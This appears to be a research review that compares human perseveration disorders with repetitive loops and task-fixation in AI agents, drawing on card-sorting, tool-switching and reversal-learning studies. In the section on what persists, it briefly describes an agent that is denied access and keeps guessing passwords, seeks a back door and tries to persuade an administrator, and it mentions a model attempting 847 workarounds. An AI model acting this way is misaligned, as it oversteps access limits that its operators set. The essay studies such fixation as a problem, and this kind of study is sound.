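# What human perseveration disorders suggest about goal disengagement in AI agents

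## What perseveration is and what dropping a goal requires

Perseveration is the repetition or continuation of a response, rule or goal after the circumstances that justified it have changed. After a large stroke in the left half of the brain, one man kept pointing to the same wrong items in a comprehension test. AI agents, programs in which a language model acts by calling software tools, sometimes repeat a failed call exactly, right after receiving the error message.

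Neurologists have written about perseveration in people since the 1890s. Engineers mostly treat repetition in AI agents as a defect and contain it with loop detectors and step limits. Agents also show a broader pattern called task-fixation, which means continuing to pursue a task after it has become impossible, unwanted or unauthorised, whatever the cause. We don't yet know whether any of this behaviour shares a cause with human perseveration. If it does, a century of clinical research may help to explain and correct it, but if the two only look alike, engineers who rely on clinical explanations will choose the wrong repair.

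### Kinds and causes of perseveration

Neisser introduced the term "perseveration" in 1895, presuming that disorders as different as psychosis and aphasia shared a common deficit (Lamar and Libon, 2018, *Perseveration*). Classifications soon followed because the behaviours were so varied. Liepmann proposed three types in 1905, and Sandson and Albert's 1984 classification, now widely used, also has three.

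In stuck-in-set perseveration, a person keeps using a category or rule that no longer applies, like a patient who goes on sorting cards by colour after the examiner's feedback shows that colour is no longer the right rule. In recurrent perseveration, a person unintentionally repeats an earlier response when given a new stimulus. For example, someone who has correctly named a picture of a key says "key" again on seeing a cup. In continuous perseveration, a person prolongs a movement without a break, as when a patient asked to draw one loop draws a string of them. Sandson and Albert linked the stuck-in-set kind to poor executive control and the frontal lobes, and the recurrent kind to memory traces that stay too active after use, following damage to the rear of the left hemisphere. They attributed the continuous kind to faulty motor output, most often after damage to the basal ganglia, structures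 deep in the brain that help to start and stop movements.

That mapping is not settled. *Perseveration Found in a Human Drawing Task* links stuck-in-set perseveration to Parkinson's disease and continuous perseveration to right-hemisphere damage. *We Move or Are We Moved?*, a review of semivoluntary movements, notes that researchers still disagree about how to classify perseveration.

Most of the human evidence in the comparison with agents comes from four conditions. Damage to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, weakens planning and the control of behaviour by rules. Perseveration is a main symptom when the damage is extensive, though *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks* finds surprisingly little systematic research into how it arises. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have obsessions (recurrent, invasive thoughts)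 or compulsions. Lewis, Fineberg and Cañamero (2019), in *A Robot Model of OC-Spectrum Disorders*, describe compulsions as strong urges to carry out repetitive or ritualised acts such as handwashing or checking. People with an addiction keep taking a drug despite the harm it does. Many addictive drugs appear to hijack the brain's reward signals, according to Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, commonly a stroke. Aphasic patients with recurrent perseveration often fully intend to say the right word but repeat an earlier one instead, and the essay *Perseveration happens!* (2007) describes this as something that happens to them.

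So perseveration is a symptom with several causes, and these four conditions are not the only ones. *Disentangling the Neuroanatomical Correlates of Perseveration from Unilateral Spatial Neglect* (Kleinman, DuBois and colleagues, 2013) examined 87 patients within a day of a right-hemisphere stroke. Forty of them went back to targets they had already marked, and 24 of those 40 showed no neglect of one side of space, a condition that might otherwise have explained the repetition.

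Clinicians need to distinguish the causes of perseveration because the treatments can differ. In Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, a patient may repeat a question for hours, which can look like OCD. *Psychiatric symptoms of Huntington's disease* advises doctors to separate the two because their treatments differ considerably. It notes that the perseverating patient is usually unaware of the problem and untroubled by it. Awareness is not a reliable marker in general, though, since a patient with aphasia may know that the word they are repeating is wrong. Laboratory tests do not always distinguish the causes either. *The rat's not for turning* (Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues, 2015) points out that people with Parkinson's disease, autism, depression and schizophrenia can all fail the standard tests of mental flexibility in similar ways. It leaves open whether the disorders share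 an underlying dysfunction or the tests are too coarse to tell different dysfunctions apart. The same ambiguity applies to any comparison of patients with machines.

### What persists, and what stopping takes

A person or an agent can persist in a movement, a method or a goal. The patient who cannot let go after a handshake persists in a movement. For a software agent, the closest equivalent to a movement is a single output, such as one tool call with one set of arguments. An agent that keeps guessing different passwords persists in a method. If it gives up guessing, looks for a back door and then tries to persuade the administrator to grant access, it has changed its method twice but kept its goal. In one such case, which Anthropic published in April 2026, a model attempted a failing task 847 times, using increasingly exotic workarounds.

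These levels can be measured separately. In a joint test by several AI safety institutes, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two unnamed models worked on computer-security puzzles. The testers counted an action as repetitive when an agent called the same tool with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns. They found this in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's. They also used an automated reading of the transcripts to detect fixation on one approach, which was much more common on hard puzzles. The models also differed in how long they pursued the goal. In the harder puzzle set, Model E used its entire token allowance (the amount of text it could read and write) on about 81% of the tasks it failed, while Model F usually called a "give up" tool long before that point. Doubling Model E's allowance hardly raised its success rate. However,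 Model E still solved more puzzles overall than Model F, so being quicker to quit does not in itself make an agent better.

Goal disengagement means withdrawing effort from a goal and ceasing to be guided by it. It takes four steps, and a fault in any of them can leave the same behaviour on view:

- registering failure, so that news of it reaches whatever controls behaviour;
- lowering the value of the action or the goal in the light of that news;
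- suppressing the old response, which may be strong from practice or recent use even when its value has dropped;
- taking up an alternative, whether a new action, a new rule or a new goal.

The four steps are a way to sort evidence, and a brain or a program may not go through them in order. There is good reason to think that the steps can fail separately. The aphasic patient who hears the wrong word come out, for example, has registered the failure but cannot suppress the response.

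Animal research separates the last two steps more rigorously. In a typical experiment, a rat learns that choosing option A brings a reward and choosing option B does not, and the experimenter then swaps the two. A rat that keeps choosing A may be unable to let go of A, or it may be avoiding B, which never brought a reward before the swap. Nilsson and colleagues call the first perseverance and the second learned non-reward. Counting errors cannot distinguish them, because both options are available in every trial. Researchers can isolate perseverance by replacing B with a new option, so that the remaining errors come from attachment to A and not from avoidance of B. Researchers usually interpret errors after a swap as an inability to let go, but some may reflect a reluctance to take up the alternative.

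### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the scoring never credits stopping, this process does not train the model to stop.

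Once the model is in use the weights normally stay fixed. What changes is the context, the text the model can read when it chooses its next output. Around the model sits the harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps its record and decides when a run ends. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is the action the model writes, oₜ is the observation that comes back (a result or an error message), and ⊕ means "append to the record". Then the model reads the longer context and writes again. A person who fails at something may carry away a lasting change in the brain. An agent in the middle of a run carries away only some extra lines of text, and whatever it does differently next time must come from those lines or from the element of chance in sampling.

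Gumaan tested whether the extra lines help. The measure is the *corrective gain* of a failure record:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes action a in context C, and a is an action that has just failed. A positive G means the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely. G was negative for all six small models in the study (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always wrote their most probable output, they produced the exact failed call on 19% of items after the failure and on none before it.

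To find out why, Gumaan kept the failed call in the record but replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of the repetition came from the presence of the call's text, which language models tend strongly to copy. The error message itself had a small effect, and in one of the two test environments it made the models less likely to repeat the call. This is evidence against a remark in the safety institutes' report that an agent which repeats itself is unable to process feedback. The small models did process the feedback, but their tendency to copy outweighed it. Frontier models are far larger, and the copying effect shrank as size increased within the range Gumaan tested, so the figures do not apply directly to them.

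Loops have other sources too. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had a model work at a mechanical puzzle with movable joints. When a joint would not move, the puzzle looked the same after the attempt as before it, and the context contained nothing new to guide the next attempt. The more often trials contained loops, the lower the success rate (a correlation of −0.69), and moderate noise in the observations seemed to help by breaking up the loops. Other loops come from the harness, the program that runs the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential endless loops, many of them simple retries with no upper limit. In such cases, the model may behave sensibly at each step while the harness keeps prompting it to try again.

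### Three tests of a real analogue

Psychiatric researchers have long had to decide when a mouse that grooms itself bald is a model of a human disorder. Lewis and colleagues apply their criteria to robots. *Face validity* means that the behaviour looks like the symptom. *Construct validity* means that the underlying mechanisms are alike. *Predictive validity* means that the model reliably predicts features of the human disorder, above all which treatments will work. Every comparison of patients and agents begins with face validity. To count as a real analogue, an agent's behaviour should pass three harder tests: the same computation produces the behaviour and the symptom, altering that computation has the same effect in patients and agents, and both respond to the same remedy.

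Systems made of different materials can perform "the same computation." Schulz and Dayan use a familiar distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Brains and computers differ most in material, but they face similar problems and may arrive at similar procedures, with similar weaknesses. In Schulz and Dayan's example, a "model-free" learner stores a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought and chooses by that estimate, without working out consequences. When the world changes, the estimate lags behind, and the learner keeps choosing an action after its own experience has shown it to be wrong. This mechanism could produce perseveration in both people and trained machines, but it needs stored values that experience updates slowly. A language-model agent with fixed weights updates no such values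 during a run, so the lag could arise in its training but cannot explain why it repeats a call two seconds after the call failed.

*Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)*, a mathematical account of how brains choose actions, offers a possible closer parallel. In this account, someone asked to copy three claps sees, hears and feels their own clapping, and the brain treats those sensations as evidence that they are clapping. Normally, a prediction of the outcome ends the clapping. If frontal damage weakens that prediction, the evidence from the action dominates and the clapping continues. In Gumaan's small models, too, the trace of an action favours its own repetition and the corrective signal is too weak. The similarity is suggestive, but Gumaan measured the effect in models, while the account of the brain is a theory illustrated with an imagined patient.

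What a test by alteration looks like is clearest in the robot that Lewis and colleagues built. The machine, 5 cm across, had to keep up its energy by visiting bright patches on the floor and keep up its "coat" by rubbing against posts. It held a score of up to 1,000 for each need, and ten times a second it acted on the largest of its motivations:

motivation = deficit + deficit × 0.05 × cue

The deficit is the gap between the target score and the current one, and the cue, from 0 to 100, reflects how strongly the robot senses the relevant object. The researchers changed only the target for the coat. With a target of 1,000, the robot always stopped grooming in time to look for food. With a target of 1,200, which the coat could never reach, the deficit never fell below 200, and in 17 runs the robot groomed until its energy ran out, with the coat on one side already perfect. Under the formula,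 the motivation to groom beside a post with a perfect coat is 6 × (T − 1,000), where T is the target. The motivation to feed, with no food in range, cannot exceed 1,000, so above a target of about 1,167 the motivation to groom is always stronger.

The design follows a theory of OCD that the psychiatrist Roger Pitman proposed in 1987, in which no behaviour can reduce a persistent error signal to zero. The machine's builders know this mechanism completely and can switch it on at will. Lewis and colleagues still claim only "limited and indirect construct validity", because they found little direct investigation of Pitman's theory in patients. The evidence for the analogy is therefore weaker on the human side than on the machine side.

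They also say that the robot lacks predictive validity. A main treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face the trigger, refrain from the compulsion and find that the urge fades. The robot cannot learn, so stopping it from grooming would not change its later behaviour. The same problem arises with agents. One of Gumaan's remedies prevents the model from writing the text of a failed call again, which resembles response prevention. But it doesn't change the weights, so nothing in the model corresponds to a fading urge. The other results also lack a clinical counterpart. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call did not reduce it. Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake.

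### A shared name: "obsessive-computational disorder"

The most detailed attempt to apply psychiatric categories to machines is Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), which sorts 32 dysfunctions of AI systems into seven groups, modelled on a diagnostic manual. One of the cognitive dysfunctions is "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", in which a system gets stuck in unnecessary, repetitive loops of reasoning. Watson and Hessami call the framework "unequivocally analogical, not literal" and do not claim that machines are conscious or suffer. They require each disorder to have a plausible cause specific to AI, so the cause need not be the same as in humans.

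Their evidence concerns the labels. Twelve volunteers read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average they chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, and two self-described experts reached a kappa of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One item concerned Auto-GPT, an early agent program that users in 2023 found running up bills while "looping aimlessly". One of the possible answers was Obsessive-Computational Disorder, described as the system getting stuck in useless, repetitive loops. Agreement on an item like that shows face validity, meaning that people can match a description to a definition. The study did not apply any of the three tests, since the volunteers had no information about the computation behind the loop and nobody altered a mechanism or tried a remedy.

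Watson and Hessami want diagnosis to guide repair, but loops with different causes can get the same diagnosis and need different repairs. If a loop like Auto-GPT's comes from the text of a failed call left in the context, an engineer would rewrite that text. If it comes from observations that look the same after every attempt, the engineer would vary them, and if it comes from a harness with no limit on retries, the engineer would add one.

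## Card sorting after frontal-lobe damage, and agents whose tools stop working

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, separates some causes of perseveration by the kind of mistake a person makes. It measures set-shifting, or switching from one rule for sorting or acting to another when feedback shows that the rule has changed. Clinicians give it to patients with suspected frontal-lobe damage, and AI researchers now give it to language models. In 2026 one researcher replaced the cards with software tools that stop working without notice.

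### Two ways to get a card wrong

Four key cards stay in front of the subject: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The examiner hands over another card, such as one with two red crosses, and asks the subject to match it to a key card without explaining the rule. This card matches the red triangle by colour, the two stars by number and the three crosses by shape. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so, and the subject has to find the new one. In the procedure Kolb (2022) describes in *Brenda Milner*, the test ends when the subject has completed six such runs, called categories, or has used all 128 cards.

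Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape and the next card shows four green triangles. The subject puts it with the green stars and hears "incorrect". That first mistake was unavoidable, but if the subject keeps matching by colour, the later mistakes are *perseverative errors*, because they follow a rule that feedback has already ruled out. In a *set-loss error*, the rule is still colour and the last several matches were right, but the subject suddenly matches by number. Cooper (2024), in *Error in Sequential Action*, points out that in healthy ageing the rate of set-loss errors is related to age but the rate of perseverative errors is not. The two kinds of error therefore probably have different causes.

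Healthy people make both perseverative and set-loss errors. On average, the 47 adults in Cooper's study sorted about 99 of the 128 cards correctly, completed 7.4 categories, and made 20 perseverative errors and two set-loss errors. The usual scoring counts the first mistake after each rule change as perseverative, so up to seven of the 20 were unavoidable.

A simple model that Cooper fitted to these data shows how perseveration could arise from slow updating. The subject divides attention among colour, number and shape, and each "incorrect" moves it:

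a′ = (1 − p) · a + p · s

Here a is the present division of attention, s is the division that the latest feedback favours, and p, between 0 and 1, is sensitivity to punishment. If someone attends almost entirely to colour, and each card matches each key card in only one way, every failure multiplies the attention on colour by (1 − p). One failure halves that attention when p is 0.5, but it takes seven to bring it below half when p is 0.1. If choices follow attention, the person will sort by colour on most of those seven trials. The healthy adults had an average p of about 0.5. One version of the fitted model made only 15 perseverative errors, compared with 20 for people, and nearly four set-loss errors, compared with two. People perseverated most after the first change, before they had learned that rules change, and the model cannot represent that kind of surprise.

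### What frontal surgery does to sorting

The psychologist Brenda Milner linked the test to the frontal lobes through her work with epilepsy patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute. Surgeons there removed the tissue that was causing seizures and drew what they had taken out, so Milner knew where the damage was decades before brain scans could have shown it. According to a Spanish-language poster that summarises her 1963 paper, *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, 71 patients took the test before and after their operations, and another 23 had had surgery some time earlier.

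Kolb reproduces the averages that Milner published the following year. Patients who lost tissue from the dorsolateral (upper outer) part of the frontal lobe completed 3.3 categories before surgery and 1.4 after it, and their errors rose from 54.9 to 73.2. Patients with removals further back in the brain completed about as many categories as before (4.5, then 4.6) and made fewer errors. A third group, with removals from the temporal lobe and the orbital part of the frontal lobe, above the eyes, went from 5.3 categories to 4.9. The dorsolateral patients were the weakest sorters even before surgery, presumably because the diseased tissue was already working badly. But each group was compared with itself, so epilepsy or low ability can't easily explain the later drop.

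These averages cover all errors, so they do not show how many were perseverative. Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage*, counted each kind of error separately in 35 patients with frontal damage, 11 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. Patients with dorsolateral damage, or with damage high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, completed fewer categories and kept using the old rule. They also repeated responses that the examiner had just called wrong. Nine of the frontal patients never completed the first category. They had stuck from the start to a rule of their own that had never worked.

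By then many clinicians doubted that failing the test was evidence of frontal-lobe damage. Stuss and colleagues cite many studies in which patients with definite frontal damage sorted well, or patients with damage in other regions sorted badly. Sorting cards takes language, visual search and memory as well as flexibility, and a fault in any of them can lower the score. Their own results suggest that the test is sensitive to some frontal damage, once the examiner has excluded patients with severe language problems or neglect of one side of space. Ten patients with injuries low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes did as well as healthy people on the standard version, but began to lose correct rules more often when the examiner told them the three possible rules.

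Stuss and colleagues also varied how much help people got. After the standard 128 cards, the examiner named the three sorting rules and gave 64 more cards. For a final 64, the examiner also told people when the rule was changing, but not what it was changing to. Every group improved with instruction, including the healthy one, but the impaired frontal groups still did worse than the healthy group. So having to discover the rules accounted for only part of their difficulty.

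### Children who know the rule and do not use it

In the children's version of the task, the experimenter states the rules, so the child doesn't have to discover them. Philip Zelazo and colleagues published the best-known study of it in 1996. A child sees two trays, marked for instance with a blue truck and a red flower, and gets cards showing red trucks and blue flowers. The child first sorts by colour, putting red trucks with the red flower. The experimenter then announces a switch to shape and explains that trucks go with the truck and flowers with the flower. Most five-year-olds switch, but most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even though the experimenter repeats the new rule before each card.

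The same three-year-olds usually point to the correct tray when asked where the trucks go in the shape game. But when they are handed a red truck a moment later, they put it in the other tray. They can't be making this mistake because they don't know the new rule or didn't notice the change, since they have just answered a question about the new rule correctly.

Bruce Morton and Yuko Munakata built a neural network in 2002 to show how this could happen. It has two kinds of memory. *Latent memory* consists of changes in connection strength. Each time the network sorts a red card into the red tray, learning strengthens the path from "red" to that tray, and the path stays strong after the colour game ends. *Active memory* consists of units that hold the current rule by continuing to fire. These units stand for the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, and recurrent connections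 keep them firing by feeding their activity back to them.

When the shape game begins, the active units for shape support the truck tray, while the strengthened path from "red" supports the other tray. The network sorts the card into whichever tray has stronger support. Morton and Munakata simulated older children by strengthening the network's recurrent connections. This made the activity for the new rule strong enough to override the habit, which it had been too weak to do in younger networks. On this account, children outgrow perseveration by holding the new rule more firmly, without the habit having to be erased.

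The model also explains why children can correctly answer a question about the new rule but still sort by the old one. "Where do the trucks go?" mentions a shape and no colour, so it does not trigger the colour habit, and even a weak shape rule is enough to produce the answer. A red truck triggers both the habit and the rule, so a question containing the same conflict should be as hard as the sorting. Munakata and Yerys tested this in 2001 by asking where the red trucks go in the shape game, and the gap between what children said and what they did largely disappeared.

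Zelazo and colleagues instead argued that a three-year-old can use either pair of rules but cannot yet place both under a higher rule of the form "if we are playing shape, then…". This account is hard to distinguish from Morton and Munakata's by behaviour, since keeping the current game more firmly in mind would help under both. Morton and Munakata's account is more useful here because it specifies a mechanism, which seems quite similar to the distinction between a language model's weights and its context.

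### Language models and the cards

Some earlier language models failed the test in a way that suggests they had trouble specifically with switching rules. Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, described the cards in text to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a single rule held throughout, the model got at least 98% of the cards right with any of the rules. When the rule changed after every six correct answers in a row, it got 28.5% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A player who tried the three rules in turn would lose at most two cards per change and so would score at least 75%, or six of every eight cards.

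Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, found that the same model could do far better if it reasoned first. They tested it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64 cards, ten times in each of four conditions that combined text or image cards with immediate answers or step-by-step reasoning. When answering immediately, no model averaged more than half a category with either text or images. With reasoning and text, the three models averaged 4.6 to 5.0 categories, compared with 4.7 for 30 healthy adults. With reasoning and images, Claude averaged 4.8, but the other two fell to 2.5 and 2.9. The same pattern appeared in a disguised version about alien planetary systems, so the models had probably not just memorised the test.

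Most of the mistakes in the immediate-answer conditions were not perseverative. The models changed their answers without following any rule for long, unlike patients with the classic frontal pattern. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of this in open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With instructions adapted from those for human subjects, the models sorted 12% to 41% of cards correctly, against 77% for healthy adults. Perseverative errors made up at most 9% of the models' responses, compared with 12% of the adults'. The models seldom found a rule they could have persisted with, so their lower rate does not show that they were more flexible than people.

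Reasoning helped these smaller models much less. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B never got above 30%, and Qwen3-8B reached 53% at best. Their chains of thought often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens, and some reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. One chain from Qwen3-8B shows how a set-loss error starts. It correctly stated that sorting by count had just earned a "correct", but then raised the possibility that the rule had changed, although the instructions were to keep a rule that worked.

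By 2026 the stronger models could sort text cards about as well as people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models and 11 people. A rule was complete after five correct matches in a row, and the score for that rule was five divided by the number of guesses taken. On the easier text version, eight of the ten models averaged between 0.76 and 0.85, and the people averaged 0.82. GPT-5 never returned to a rule that feedback had eliminated. The models differed more on the image version. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro sorted images as well as text, or nearly as well, while o4-mini fell from 0.79 to 0.35 and Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.84 to 0.11. People's scores fell by only 0.03. These drops are weak evidence about flexibility, since the rules and feedback were the same in both versions. More likely, the models misread some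 cards and so drew the wrong conclusions about the rule from the feedback.

Some of the weaker models often made one kind of error but rarely the other, as some people do. On the easier image version, o4-mini made mistakes on 32% of turns after it had acquired the right rule, but chose an already eliminated rule on only 9% of the turns where it could have. GLM-4.5V was tested on a harder text version, in which an extra attribute added a fourth possible rule. It found the first rule within seven cards and never slipped once it had a rule, but it chose an eliminated rule 68% of the time and completed only three rules out of eight. Of all these results, this is the closest to the pattern in Milner's patients. But with three possible rules, the same model chose eliminated ones only 2% of the time, so its failure depended on the extra attribute rather than a general inability to switch.

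Hao and colleagues infer more than these scores support. When they asked the models to play patients with impaired flexibility, the models made patient-like errors, and the researchers took this as a hint that models and brains have a similar architecture for set-shifting. But an actor with a healthy brain who had read about frontal damage could make the same errors. Haznitrama and colleagues are more careful, and say that matching human scores would not show that a model has the same underlying mechanism.

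### When the reliable tool changes

An AI agent may have several tools that do the same job, and the service behind one of them can fail without any change in the tool's description. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turns this situation into a card-sorting test. On each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to find a time for a meeting. The agent has three groups of five lookup tools with different names and identical functions. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the other two return only a failure notice. Nothing in the tools' names or descriptions indicates which group works.

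Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and resumes it as three copies. In one copy A starts working again, in another the work passes to C, which has never worked before, and in the third B continues. After 25 more turns, Ye splits each copy in three the same way, which gives nine histories of 90 turns. Ye ran every model through this tree 16 times.

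The copy in which B continues is the no-shift control, which gives the design an advantage over any study of patients. Milner could compare patients before and after surgery, but could not test the same patient, with the same memories, both with and without a rule change. Here the copies have an identical past, so a difference between them must come from the change or from chance. The difference was large in DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose set-shifting accuracy was 0.82 when B continued after turn 40, 0.41 when A came back and 0.38 when C took over.

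Accuracy in this test has an unusual definition, and the results for GPT-5.5 make no sense without it. For each stretch of turns after a possible change, Ye takes the share s of the agent's lookup calls that went to the working group. Accuracy, written Φ, is the product of the shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool on every turn always gets the information it needs, but its share of calls to the working tool is 1/2. Its Φ is therefore 1/4 after two stretches and 1/8 after three. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. Its Φ was 0.27 when A came back and 0.28 in the control, where nothing had changed at turn 40, so its low score can't be a failure to adapt to the change.

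Ye therefore reports three measures besides Φ. The first is how often the agent never calls the working group. The second is how often it completes the task, which requires at least one call to the working group, all the necessary supporting calls and no forbidden action, such as sending an email unasked. The third is rigidity, the fraction of stretches in which the agent called exactly the same set of groups on every turn that included a lookup.

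| Model | Same routine throughout a stretch | Turns without the working group, after C took over | Tasks completed, after C took over | Φ, usual prompt | Φ, told to switch after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 13% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 34% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 66% | 39% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 57% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

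(The third and fourth columns cover the 25 turns after the first change to C. The two Φ columns are averages over all the histories.)

GPT-5.5 and MiMo have almost the same Φ under the usual prompt but very different problems. After C took over, GPT-5.5 called all three groups on about half of its turns. That wastes calls, and an operator who pays per call might object, but it protects the agent when any service may fail. On 39% of its turns, MiMo left out the only group that worked. Like GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 kept calling other groups along with C after C took over, and it completed 99% of its tasks, though Ye ran it only six times.

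An agent that leaves out the working group can be perseverating on B only if it had settled on B. Ye counted a run as settled if at least 80% of its lookup calls went to B in the last five turns before the change. Twelve of DeepSeek's 16 runs qualified, as did ten of Gemini's, but only two each for GPT-5.5 and MiMo. When the settled DeepSeek runs later missed the working group, they went back to B every time, and the Gemini runs did so 93% of the time. This is the classic perseverative error, and it was frequent in Gemini, whose settled runs left out the working group on 71% of turns after C took over. Some of DeepSeek's other runs had never settled on B. In one, the agent chose group A at the start and was still calling two A tools per turn after turn 40, although A had stopped working at turn 15. It noted "All failed", took a time from a supporting tool that compares time zones, and drafted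 the email anyway. That run resembles Stuss and colleagues' nine patients, who never completed a first category, more than it resembles a patient who learns a rule and then cannot leave it.

MiMo's record of one turn suggests another cause. The agent had been using tools from groups A and B together, and when group C took over, it called eight tools from A and B without trying any from C. All eight returned "false". The agent took this to mean that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email asking for other days. Greater flexibility would not have helped, because the agent did not realize that the results gave it a reason to switch tools.

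Ye tested a clearer error message on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, on a path where the work passed from A to B to C and back to A. The message said that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable. It made almost no difference to Φ in either model, though GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often. Each model had only four or five runs, and Ye did not try the message on MiMo, which seemed to need it most.

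Ye got a larger effect by adding a few lines to the prompt, which told the agent to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, change groups as soon as it failed and avoid mixing groups in one turn. DeepSeek stopped leaving out the working group after a change to C, and its Φ rose from 0.38 to 0.74. GPT-5.5's Φ rose more, from 0.14 to 0.86, but this may not reflect a bigger improvement, because the model had already been completing most tasks and the instruction not to mix groups was bound to raise a score that penalises mixing. MiMo went from 0.13 to 0.15 and left out the working group slightly more often than before. Ye links the difference to general capability, because the two models that followed the instruction also rank higher on a broad index of benchmark results, but four models from four developers are too few to establish this.

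The instruction resembles the help that Stuss and colleagues gave their patients, and in both cases some subjects improved much more than others. However, this is a weak test of whether the two share a mechanism. Healthy people also sorted better when they knew the rules, and when a remedy helps nearly everyone, its success doesn't show what was wrong with those who needed it.

### Are weights and context the two kinds of memory?

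In Morton and Munakata's terms, a language model's weights would be its latent memory, which forms slowly through practice, and its context would be the active memory that holds the current rule. An instruction to switch would then work like an older child's firmer hold on the current rule, and MiMo's trained tendencies would be too strong for the instruction to override. De Langis and colleagues similarly distinguish the long-term knowledge a model gains in training from the working memory its context provides.

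The analogy does not hold for how the habit forms. In the child's network, sorting by colour strengthens the connections during the colour game. An agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so its habit of using B can only come from the record of 25 successful turns in the context. Ye's controls support this. When the groups swapped roles in a small further test of GPT-5.5, the results depended on the history of use rather than the particular tools, which is hard to explain by a preference from training. The old routine and the evidence against it are therefore both in the context, which the agent reads before each call. The weights contribute a general tendency in how the agent uses that record, such as the tendency to copy earlier calls that Gumaan measured in small models.

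Active memory in the child's network is also fragile, which causes the perseveration. A model's context is not fragile in this way, and in Ye's runs every earlier turn remained available word for word to the end. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, where people manage about seven, but they sorted cards far worse than people. If the context were active memory in Morton and Munakata's sense, such a strong store should have made the models good at switching. One reason it didn't may be that the context holds the cards and verdicts but not the rule. A child hears the new rule before every card, while a model has to work it out again from the history each time unless it has written down its guess. Haznitrama and colleagues supplied running notes of recent guesses and results, which helped most on the hardest image version, though the gain fell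 just short of statistical significance.

The difference between the two accounts can be tested. If an agent's attachment to B is in the context, then deleting the early turns in which B succeeded should remove the attachment completely. Gumaan got more repetition after deleting failed attempts, but those were evidence against an action, whereas this test would delete evidence for one. No such deletion is possible in a child, and on Morton and Munakata's account the strengthened connections would remain even if the child forgot the colour game entirely. Kennedy and Nowak's results also suggest that an agent's attachment is in the context, since Gemini 1.5 Pro could use every rule in a fresh context but failed when several followed one another in the same one. The results aren't conclusive, because a game with one unchanging rule is also easier.

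An agent with a habit trained into its weights would be a closer counterpart to the three-year-old. Developers could reward a model over thousands of training runs for using one tool, then state in its context that the tool no longer works and give it another. The habit would be stored in the weights and the rule in the context, separate as they are in the child's network, and developers could vary the strength of each. Ye's test deliberately excludes this case by giving the tools neutral names and leaving the agent to learn everything about them during the run.

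## Reversal learning: how losses change a choice

In a *reversal learning* test, a rat learns to choose A over B, and then the experimenter swaps which one is rewarded. This is simpler than card sorting because there is only one alternative, so the subject doesn't have to search for a new rule. Researchers can therefore measure how strongly losses change the choices of people, monkeys, rats and language models.

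### Which part of the brain the task depends on

In a typical reversal task for monkeys, two small objects cover two food wells, and at first half a peanut always lies under the same object. Once the monkey picks that object almost every time, the experimenter puts the peanut under the other one. When the monkey has learned this too, the experimenter switches the peanut back, and repeats this for several reversals.

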